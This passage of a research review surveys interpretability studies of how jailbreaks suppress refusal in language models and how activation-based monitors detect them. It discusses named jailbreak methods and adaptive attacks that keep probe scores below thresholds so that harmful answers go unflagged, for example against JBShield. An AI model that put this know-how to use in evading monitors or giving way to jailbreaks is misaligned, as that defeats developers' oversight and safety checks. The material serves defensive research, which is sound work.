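Transformer activations tend to point in broadly similar directions whatever the text, which alone could raise the cosine similarities between jailbreak vectors. To check this, the researchers computed one vector from translating the requests into Italian, which seldom worked as a jailbreak, and another from contrasting happy and sad statements. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to one another, although the gap was smaller in MPT 7B.

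The main experiment used prompts that had all produced harmful answers. The researchers subtracted each vector at every token while the model answered prompts of every type, and counted how many jailbreaks still worked. They then removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and repeated the test.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
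| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The complete vectors stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, including those of other types. Three Llama models resisted most types of jailbreak, so the researchers could build only two or three vectors for each model. With these vectors, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 85% with a random vector, but the test covered at most 50 prompts per model.

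The vectors were almost certain to share something, because the models refused most of the plain requests and answered many of the jailbroken ones. Each vector therefore contains whatever distinguishes an upcoming answer from an upcoming refusal. The vectors also come from a template token, where refusal tends to dominate, so subtracting any of them may have much the same effect as adding the refusal direction. That would explain why the vectors transfer, even if the jailbreaks prevent refusal in different ways.

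The researchers checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 percentage points. Qwen, where the vectors stopped almost every jailbreak, lost 16 points. MMLU does not measure whether the models would still answer harmless questions in the same jailbreak prompts.

### How much of the overlap is harmfulness

Ball and colleagues proposed that the jailbreaks all reduce the harmfulness signal. The middle column of the table supports this for Vicuna and Qwen, where the vectors lost much of their effect without the harmfulness direction. But even then, the vectors stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did, and in MPT, removing the direction changed almost nothing. The cos similarities between the vectors also fell only slightly without the harmfulness direction.

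The vectors must therefore have something else in common. It could simply be the presence of extra instructions around the request, since neither the Italian vector nor the happiness vector involved any.

The two jailbreak types that caused the largest falls in the harmfulness signal hide the request among harmless writing tasks, but they did not have the highest success rates. One of them, which asks for a series of poems and short texts, succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B, while a persona jailbreak with a smaller fall succeeded on 97%. In Qwen, another persona jailbreak caused a fairly small fall and succeeded on about 96%. The signal was measured by cosine similarity, so the unrelated writing tasks may only have diluted it.

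In MPT 7B, the measured harmfulness signal fell only slightly under every jailbreak. The researchers may have estimated this model's harmfulness direction poorly. When they added the direction to MPT's activations on a harmless question about peaceful activism, the model hedged and then answered, whereas the Vicuna and Qwen models refused similar questions. This is only one example per model, so it remains unclear whether jailbreaks work differently in MPT or the researchers failed to find its harmfulness signal.

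Ball and colleagues accept that suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness is not the only mechanism. They suggest that a model may detect the harm and still comply because its training to follow instructions has a stronger influence.

### Signals that favour compliance

If instruction-following can override the safety signal, a jailbreak might work by strengthening the model's tendency to answer, without weakening that signal. Deng and colleagues left this possibility open. *JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, measured both the tendency to answer and the safety signal under seven jailbreaks in five Llama and Vicuna models.

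The researchers looked for attention heads that directly make an apology or an agreement more likely as the next word. In Llama-2 7B, they scored each head by how much it raised "Sorry" relative to "Sure". A head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusal on harmful requests, and a head in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. They scaled the readings so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head scores 1 on plain harmless ones.

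| Prompt | Llama-2 7B, affirmation | Llama-2 7B, refusal | Vicuna 7B, affirmation | Vicuna 7B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| GCG (suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| AutoDAN (optimised template) | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GPTFuzz (altered templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
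| ReNeLLM (nested rewriting) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| CodeChameleon (code) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components, but their measurements don't show both effects for every jailbreak. In Llama-2 7B, GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and raised the affirmation head almost to its level on harmless requests. GPTFuzz greatly weakened the refusal head but barely changed the affirmation head. In Vicuna 7B, four of the seven jailbreaks left the refusal head at or near 1.

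The GCG result may be compatible with the finding that successful suffixes lower the refusal signal in Llama-2 7B, though the two seem to conflict. The GCG result measures only one head's direct effect on two words, and the suffix could lower the signal through other heads. Several readings in the full results are also within about 0.001 of 1, so the scale may flatten near the top and hide modest drops.

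He and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests and applied them to the jailbreaks. The probes classified most of the jailbreaks as harmless in roughly the first ten layers. In Llama-2 7B, they still classified ReNeLLM, DeepInception and CodeChameleon as harmless in the last layers, but by then classified AutoDAN and PAIR as harmful.

Prompts that the probe scored as more harmless also tended to have a stronger affirmation head and a weaker refusal head, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 depending on the model. But the researchers had used the probe's direction to choose the two target words, and then used those words to choose the heads, so the two measures were related from the start. The comparison also included only prompts that eventually got an answer, and the researchers did not test whether changing the heads changed the replies.

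Some of these prompts made the model refuse first and then answer. In an AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active during the opening apology, but then its activity fell and the model began to help. A measurement taken only at the first word would have counted this reply as a refusal.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar jailbreaks

If all jailbreaks changed the same signal, a probe trained on some of them should work on the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) with 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, whether the model would give a harmful answer.

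When the test included only methods from the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of training in turn. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than chance. Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning, was the exception, and its probes transferred better than those of the other models.

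Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, but the probes may have learned to recognise the methods instead of what makes them work. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a probe could do well by identifying the method and learning how often it succeeds. That would not help with a new method, and poor transfer would then be weak evidence about how jailbreaks work.

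The researchers got stronger evidence by using the probes to steer the models. They adjusted the activations until the probe predicted a successful jailbreak or a failed one, and checked that the model's general knowledge was intact. Steering towards success nearly doubled the share of plain harmful requests that the models answered, and steering towards failure reduced it by more than a short round of safety training on the same data did. Non-linear probes, which can learn more complex patterns than a weighted sum, had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. The probes had therefore detected something that affects refusal, even though they often failed to predict whether a new jailbreak method would succeed.

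Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect. Their results are also compatible with those of Ball and colleagues. As a simplified example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers, the first of which represents refusal. One jailbreak changes the activation by (−3, 3, 0) and another by (−3, 0, 3), so both reduce refusal by the same amount but differ in their other effects. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.5, close to the values Ball and colleagues found.

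Subtracting the first vector from the effect of the second leaves (0, −3, 3). The refusal entry returns to its original level, so the model may refuse, although the other two entries still differ from theirs. But a probe that learned to predict the first jailbreak's success from the middle entry would not work on the second. Jailbreaks can therefore share an effect that researchers can reverse but differ in the features that predict their success.

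### A change of character

Another explanation, suggested by role-play jailbreaks, is that the model stops answering as the assistant it was trained to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), several of them from Anthropic, looked for a signal of this change in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 characters and averaged its activations over each character's replies. These averages varied mainly along a range from professional roles, such as consultant and reviewer, to figures such as ghosts and bards. The researchers then took the model's average activations when it answered as itself and subtracted the average over the characters. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

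A test of whether the axis affects jailbreaks used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to answer a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of these produced harmful answers, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering the activations towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist, it recommended sabotage without steering and boycotts with it.

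The Assistant Axis is therefore probably not the same as the refusal direction, since adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse. The result also shows that a jailbreak can fail without a refusal, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed most of the effect.

Lu and colleagues also tried activation capping, which changes an activation only if its projection onto the axis falls below a floor τ:

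h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

The researchers set the floor close to the typical value for the Assistant and applied it in 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, they chose the floor and layers by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts.

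Moving away from the Assistant does not by itself make a model harmful. Steering in that direction made the jailbreaks only slightly more successful. In another experiment, the researchers had a model answer an innocent question in character and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, even though the two characters were about equally far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues interpret this to mean that distance from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible, and the particular character determines whether they appear.

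Measuring the first reply was a good choice, because the words of a harmful answer could have shifted the activations. The persona account is fairly convincing for jailbreaks that assign a character, but it is harder to extend to suffixes or code, which usually assign none. Lu and colleagues tested capping only on persona jailbreaks and on conversations where the model drifted out of character.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

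The same jailbreak may also work for different reasons on different requests. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore tries to explain jailbreaks one prompt at a time. Its method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, then searches for the smallest set of changes to the jailbroken run that restores the refusal.

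Before copying values from one run to another, the researchers must decide which tokens correspond, but a jailbreak can turn a short request into several paragraphs. LOCA repeats the tokens of the shorter text until the lengths match. If the request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 30, each request token is the source for three jailbreak tokens. The closing template tokens are the same in both prompts, so they match one to one.

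The next step is to rank the possible changes. A sparse autoencoder supplies a large set of features, each with its own direction, and a change consists of setting one feature at one token to its value in the plain run. Testing every combination of token and feature would take far too long, so LOCA estimates the effects instead. It compares the model's probabilities for the first word of the reply in the two runs, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The estimated effect of a change is

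d = (∇KL · v) × ((h_plain − h_jailbreak) · v)

where v is the feature's direction and the two h terms are the activations at the matched tokens. The first bracket measures how quickly the divergence changes as the feature increases. The second measures how much more of the feature the plain run has. If increasing a feature by one unit reduces the divergence by 0.5, and the plain run has 1.5 more units of it, the estimate is −0.75. LOCA selects the change with the most negative estimate.

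Finally, it makes that one change, runs the rest of the model again and recalculates all the estimates, because one change can make another unnecessary or more useful. It repeats this for up to 20 changes, and the researchers record how many it takes for the most probable first token to match that of the original refusal.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 6 to 8 changes in the early layers was enough to restore the refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about 9 changes on average, Qwen 3 8B about 10 and Gemma 2 2B about 12, all in later layers. Two earlier methods, one of them from *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, often failed to restore the refusal after 20 changes.

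The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because they were designed for other purposes and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. Both averaged a feature's influence over all tokens and chose all the changes at once. LOCA performed worse on Gemma 2 2B when the researchers gave it these two limitations, so its advantage seems to come from treating tokens separately and recalculating after each change.

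### What the changes reveal

In one example, an AutoDAN prompt told Llama that it was in "Developer Mode" and got it to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One increased a feature that responds to harmful requests, at a closing template token. The other reduced a feature that responds to requests for computer code, at a punctuation mark in the prompt. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and also made the request look like ordinary programming. If so, suppression alone doesn't explain how even this one prompt worked.

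A short list of changes is useful only if people can tell what the features represent. The explanation was much less clear in layer 3, where the same prompt needed five changes. The first reduced a feature with no obvious meaning, and the last increased a feature that responds to harmless questions. Increasing that feature should have made refusal less likely, so the researchers think they probably misinterpreted it.

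The locations are also hard to interpret. LOCA mostly chose tokens from the user's text in early layers and relied more on the closing template tokens in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the model gathers signs of harm from the request and passes them on. But when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens of the user's text at random, the method worked just as well. They suggest that most tokens of a harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, LOCA may be putting a general sign of harm back into the prompt without identifying exactly what the jailbreak removed.

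### The problem with the first token

LOCA selects changes by their effect on the first token, because generating and judging a full reply after every change would be slow. This fails when a harmful reply and a refusal begin with the same token. In one failure that Kumar and Ahuja describe, the jailbreak made the model write a refusal followed by a harmful answer, so the harmful reply began with "I", just as a plain refusal would. In another, the prompt asked for several numbered pieces of writing, and the "I" was a Roman numeral.

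In such cases the first-token probabilities are already similar, so LOCA has almost no difference to reduce and can record a refusal without preventing the harmful answer. The first word was the same in 10.0% of the Llama pairs and 5.5% of the Gemma 2 pairs. Kumar and Ahuja argue that users can anticipate the problem because most of these pairs came from a few jailbreak methods.

The opposite error is also possible, since a reply that begins with "I" can still go on to help. The researchers used an automatic judge to check the full replies to 50 Llama prompts, and LOCA prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods. But they ran this check after all 20 changes, so the claim that about six changes are enough still depends on the first token.

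### The accounts under the four tests

The comparison test supports a shared explanation only within particular types of jailbreak, such as suffixes and requests paraphrased to look harmless. Across the types that Ball and colleagues compared, jailbreaks that reduced harmfulness-related activations more were not consistently more successful. Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA only to successful jailbreaks, so it has not been tested this way. They could check whether the features it identifies stay at their normal levels when the same jailbreak fails.

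The restoration test gives both accounts their best results. LOCA intervenes more precisely, since it copies values from the plain request and changes only a few features. Ball and colleagues scaled all their vectors to the same length, so the amount they subtracted did not match what each jailbreak had changed. But restoring a signal can bring back a refusal even if losing that signal was not what made the jailbreak work. If a jailbreak works by strengthening the push towards compliance, a strong enough sign of harm might still outweigh it. Kumar and Ahuja tested only harmful requests, so the same changes might also make the model refuse a harmless question in the same prompt.

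For the lowering test, Ball and colleagues added their jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests. Depending on the vector and the model, 27% to 93% of the requests got harmful answers, compared with at most 19% for a random vector. This is good evidence that the vectors can cause compliance, but weaker evidence about harmfulness in particular, because the researchers added the whole vector. Kumar and Ahuja did not try the reverse of their changes on plain requests, so they did not test whether the few features they identified are enough to cause a jailbreak.

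Evidence from transfer only partly supports a shared mechanism. Vectors from one type of jailbreak stop others, but probes often fail on new methods. LOCA explains one prompt at a time, so its claim doesn't cover transfer, but its results could still help settle the question. Finding the same few features in hundreds of explanations across many types of jailbreak would be better evidence for a shared mechanism than the cosine similarities between average vectors.

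The most plausible reading is that many jailbreaks prevent the same late step, the formation of a refusal, in different ways. If so, researchers can stop many of them with one intervention, even though no single earlier signal predicts them all. Not every jailbreak works this way, since a prefill leaves the signals in the prompt unchanged, and Llama-3.1 8B answered Chua and colleagues' PAIR prompts despite an active refusal signal.

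## Detecting jailbreaks from internal signals

When a model answers a jailbroken request, its activations may still indicate that the request is harmful, and a monitor can use that signal. The monitor is a small calculation, usually a probe or a comparison with stored averages, that turns activations into a score while the model processes the text. If the score passes a threshold, the developer's software can block the reply, stop it partway or send the conversation for a more thorough check. Reading the activations adds very little computation because the model has to produce them anyway.

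A monitor that checks the model's activations only on the prompt can act before the model writes anything, but it works only if those activations already indicate harm. They seem to for many suffix and role-play jailbreaks, but less often for persuasion and code jailbreaks. A monitor that also checks activations during the reply may catch jailbreaks missed at the prompt, since Chua and colleagues found that harm signals returned while Llama-3.1 8B was writing its answers.

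### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard from their harmfulness score at the end of the instruction, averaged over all layers. With reference averages taken from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the score is

Δ = (1/L) Σ [cos(hₗ, harmful averageₗ) − cos(hₗ, harmless averageₗ)]

where hₗ is the request's activation at layer l and L is the number of layers. Latent Guard classifies the request as harmful if Δ is above zero. In a model with four layers, for example, differences of 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.1 would give a Δ of 0.1, so the request would count as harmful even though one layer pointed the other way. Zero is a natural threshold, but the researchers note that it may not be the best one, because the two groups probably overlap.

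The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with eight billion parameters. It shows the percentage of prompts each classified correctly, with Latent Guard first. All the jailbreaks had succeeded on the model in question.

| Type of prompt | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix jailbreaks | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
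| Template jailbreaks | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and worse in three. Its advantage was largest on persuasion, but some of the reworded requests may have been less harmful, so Llama Guard may not always have been wrong to pass them. Its largest loss was on template jailbreaks in Qwen2, of which it caught little more than half. This kind of monitor fails whenever the jailbreak lowers the harm signal as well as the refusal signal.

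The last row shows that Latent Guard wrongly flagged 21.5% of these harmless requests on Llama-3 and 8.4% on Qwen2. These requests were unusually hard cases because the models themselves had refused them, so the false alarm rate on everyday messages should be lower.

Latent Guard may also keep working after someone trains the model to answer harmful requests, since the harmfulness scores hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues tried this. But someone who knew about the monitor might also train the model to lower the score. Llama Guard doesn't have this weakness, because it is a separate model and fine-tuning the monitored one doesn't change it.

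### JBShield

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue in *JBShield* that models usually represent jailbreak prompts as harmful, and that jailbreaks succeed by adding something that favours compliance. Their proposed monitor therefore measures two directions in the model's activations. The "toxic concept" separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbroken prompts from plain harmful ones. JBShield flags a prompt only if both measurements exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should raise only the toxic measurement, and the model can refuse it without help.

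To find each direction, the researchers randomly paired prompts from the two groups and subtracted one prompt's activation at the last token from the other's. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction that accounted for most of these differences. They needed only 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks of the type they wanted to detect.

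Across nine types of jailbreak and five open-weight models, JBShield had an average accuracy of 0.95. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.94. Llama Guard had an accuracy of 0.62 and an F1 score of 0.75.

These figures do not give a clear false-alarm rate. The researchers say they tested equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing should have an accuracy of 0.5. Yet several weaker detectors have an accuracy of 0, so "accuracy" seems to mean the share of jailbreaks caught. JBShield was also calibrated on examples of each jailbreak type, which matters because probes often transfer poorly to unfamiliar methods. In a transfer test on Mistral 7B, it usually detected types it had not been calibrated on, but its F1 score fell below 0.2 on one of them.

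A harder test used 850 prompts that kept an AutoDAN jailbreak template but replaced the harmful request with a harmless one. JBShield wrongly flagged 81% of them on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, compared with 3% to 9% on the other three models. On Mistral and Vicuna 13B, the toxic reading therefore seems to respond partly to the template itself. A monitor that does this would block many people who use role-play for innocent purposes.

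### When the attacker knows about the monitor

These detection rates are for jailbreaks that attackers designed to get past the model, not the monitor. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and to succeed it must get a harmful answer without raising an alarm. Zhang and colleagues tried three such attacks on JBShield. None succeeded on more than 18% of prompts for any model, and all three failed completely on Llama-3 8B.

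Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, got a very different result on the same Llama model. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights and the monitor's settings, which is the hardest case for a defender. Such an attacker can search for prompts that keep a monitored signal low while the model still answers. In the strongest setting, the toxic reading stayed below its threshold on every attack prompt. The jailbreak reading remained high, but JBShield raises an alarm only when both are high, so it flagged none of these prompts.

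The search produced attack prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 53.4% of these got a harmful answer without being flagged. The success rate stayed between 43.6% and 64.1% after recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind. JBShield also has a second component that strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept while the model runs. With that component in use, the strongest setting still succeeded 30.7% of the time.

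According to Derya and Sunar, Bailey and others had already shown in 2024 that attackers could make activations look harmless to several leading monitors while the model produced harmful text.

### A profile across layers

Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack lowered the signal where JBShield measured it but did not keep it low throughout the model. Harmless and harmful prompts each had a fairly stable cosine similarity with the refusal direction from layer to layer. The attack prompts fell between the two groups at layer 18, but had moved back towards the harmful prompts by the final layer.

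Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) reads a model's activations at each of the last five tokens in three layers, which gives 15 readings. It compares this profile with those of 100 harmless prompts and 100 plain harmful ones, and flags any prompt that is unlike both. It needs no examples of jailbreaks. Suppressing the refusal signal can itself cause RTV to flag a prompt, because it makes the profile abnormal.

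The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is given how much they normally vary:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the prompt's list of readings, μ is the group's average, and Σ records how much each reading varies and which readings tend to change together. Suppose there were two unrelated readings, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.02. A prompt that differed from the average by 0.1 on both would be one standard deviation away on the first and five on the second, giving a distance of √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. If two readings usually rise together, a prompt in which one rises and the other falls also gets a large distance. RTV calculates the distance to both groups and uses the smaller one.

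RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to give 5% false alarms, and 81.1% of them when the threshold allowed only 1%. The researchers then adapted their attack to RTV, again with full knowledge of the defence.

| Result on Llama-3 8B | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Not given separately | 5% |
| Ordinary GCG suffixes detected | 98% | 88% |
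| Suffixes adapted to JBShield detected | About 0% | 100% |
| Success of the attack adapted to this monitor | 53.4% | 7.0% |

RTV is harder to evade with this kind of attack, which took about 13 times as many search steps and still mostly failed. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, because the change that prevents a refusal also makes the profile look less like that of a harmless prompt. But they designed both the defence and the attack, and they capped each search at 600 steps. The successful searches took 181 steps on average, so a longer search might not add many more successes, though a different method might.

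The monitor was also weaker on some standard jailbreaks. It caught 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 97% and 77%. The researchers suggest that PAIR's reworded requests are close to harmless prompts in this model. They tested only Llama-3 8B, with 50 prompts for each standard jailbreak.

### Why small false-alarm rates matter

A false-alarm rate of 5% or even 1% sounds low, but most conversations with a chat model are innocent. Let p be the share of conversations that are jailbreaks, d the share of jailbreaks the monitor detects, and f the share of innocent conversations it flags. The share of all flags that are correct is

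pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are jailbreaks. The first two rows use the detection rates reported for RTV. The third assumes a better monitor with the second row's detection rate but far fewer false alarms.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Jailbreaks caught | Innocent conversations flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
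| 5% | 100% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 81% | 81 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | 81% | 81 | 500 | 14% |

The share of the second monitor's flags that are correct depends on how common jailbreaks are. It would be about 99% in a laboratory test with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, 45% if jailbreaks made up 1 in 100 conversations, and less than 1% on this imagined service.

A developer could not reasonably refuse 50,000 innocent users a day to stop 100 jailbreaks. But it could use the monitor, which needs little computation, to choose which conversations get a more computationally intensive check. Most false alarms would then use some extra computing time, and the user would still get an answer. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built systems of this kind.

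### Anthropic's probe for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer at each token while Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and reply as text. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

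A single odd token could produce a high score, so the researchers averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens. Each training label applied to a whole exchange, even if the exchange began innocently and became harmful later. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to tokens that the probe scored as harmful, so that it wouldn't be penalised for treating an innocent opening as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a typical open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

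The complete system ran on real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores conversations without acting on the result. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%.

Anthropic's first version of these classifiers, published in 2025, refused 0.38% of traffic and increased computation by 23%. The main benefit of the probe in the new system is that it needs little computation. The whole system uses about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. However, it refuses at least as much traffic as an earlier two-stage system without a probe, which refused 0.036%.

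The probe may also detect attacks that a text classifier misses. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, but the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific questions.

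Red-teamers then made about 198,000 attempts to break the complete system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight dangerous questions in a set, and found none. One attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability because it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

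This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but not that the probe made it harder to break than the earlier two-stage system, which had no probe. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 attempts on the earlier system, so at the same rate they would have found one or two in 198,000. Experts outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, with considerable effort and automated tools. So finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours does not mean that none exist.

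Anthropic also has an advantage that JBShield did not assume. It keeps Claude's weights private, so outside attackers cannot calculate how each change to a prompt would affect the probe's score. They can only try prompts and see which ones get through.

The results are less informative about why jailbreaks work. The researchers trained the probe to recognise harmful exchanges rather than missing refusals, and it evaluates Claude's reply as well as the prompt. Harmful text in the reply alone could raise the score, even if Claude had not recognised the harm in the request.

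### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a monitor that checks only the prompt for requests to help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because defenders and attackers ask very similar questions. The paper's findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini.

Very long prompts were the hardest to classify. If a harmful request takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and each of those tokens scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is about 0.001, which looks harmless. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but among 900,000 tokens of harmless code there is a good chance that one will score highly by accident. One probe that relied on single high scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The researchers selected a probe that takes weighted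 averages over groups of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average.

The table compares it with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
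| Very long ordinary prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe is roughly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using both gave a lower overall error than either method alone. The combined system uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also report that combining the two can give a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

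When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary coding requests produces 7,000 wrong flags per million requests. However, a threshold set to avoid false alarms lets more attacks through.

The most worrying result is in the last row of the table, where the selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote a harmful request as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red teaming, but the final version made only one attempt per request and received no feedback from the probe. They had also tried a more complicated method that revised its prompts after each failure, and found it no better. Neither method let the attacker use the monitor's own calculations, as the attack that defeated JBShield did. Kramár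 and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and suggest combining probes with measures that act on a user's account instead of a single prompt.

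## Steering and training that keep safety signals active

A monitor can block a jailbroken reply, but it doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. If jailbreaks work by weakening a safety signal, a developer could also try to keep that signal strong. Steering does this by correcting the activations while the model runs. Training changes the weights so that the signal is harder to remove or the model can refuse without it.

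### Steering and harmless requests

The simplest defence adds the same amount of the refusal direction to every prompt. A successful jailbreak may already have lowered the refusal signal to the level of a harmless request, as the suffix did in Qwen 1.8B, so this defence can fail to separate the two. In the toy example, the jailbroken request and the average harmless request both have a projection of 0.71. Adding 2 units raises both to 2.71, so a model that refuses anything above 2.5 would refuse both.

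O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the trade-off in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's sixth layer and listed the features that were active while it refused one typical harmful request. They then raised each of these features in turn and kept the one that increased refusals most consistently. To steer the model, they held this feature at 10 or 12 for every prompt.

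The table compares steering against a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The single-turn requests come from WildGuard, a test set that includes jailbreaks. The multi-turn jailbreak, Crescendo, approaches a harmful request gradually over a conversation.

| Result on Phi-3 Mini | Unchanged | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
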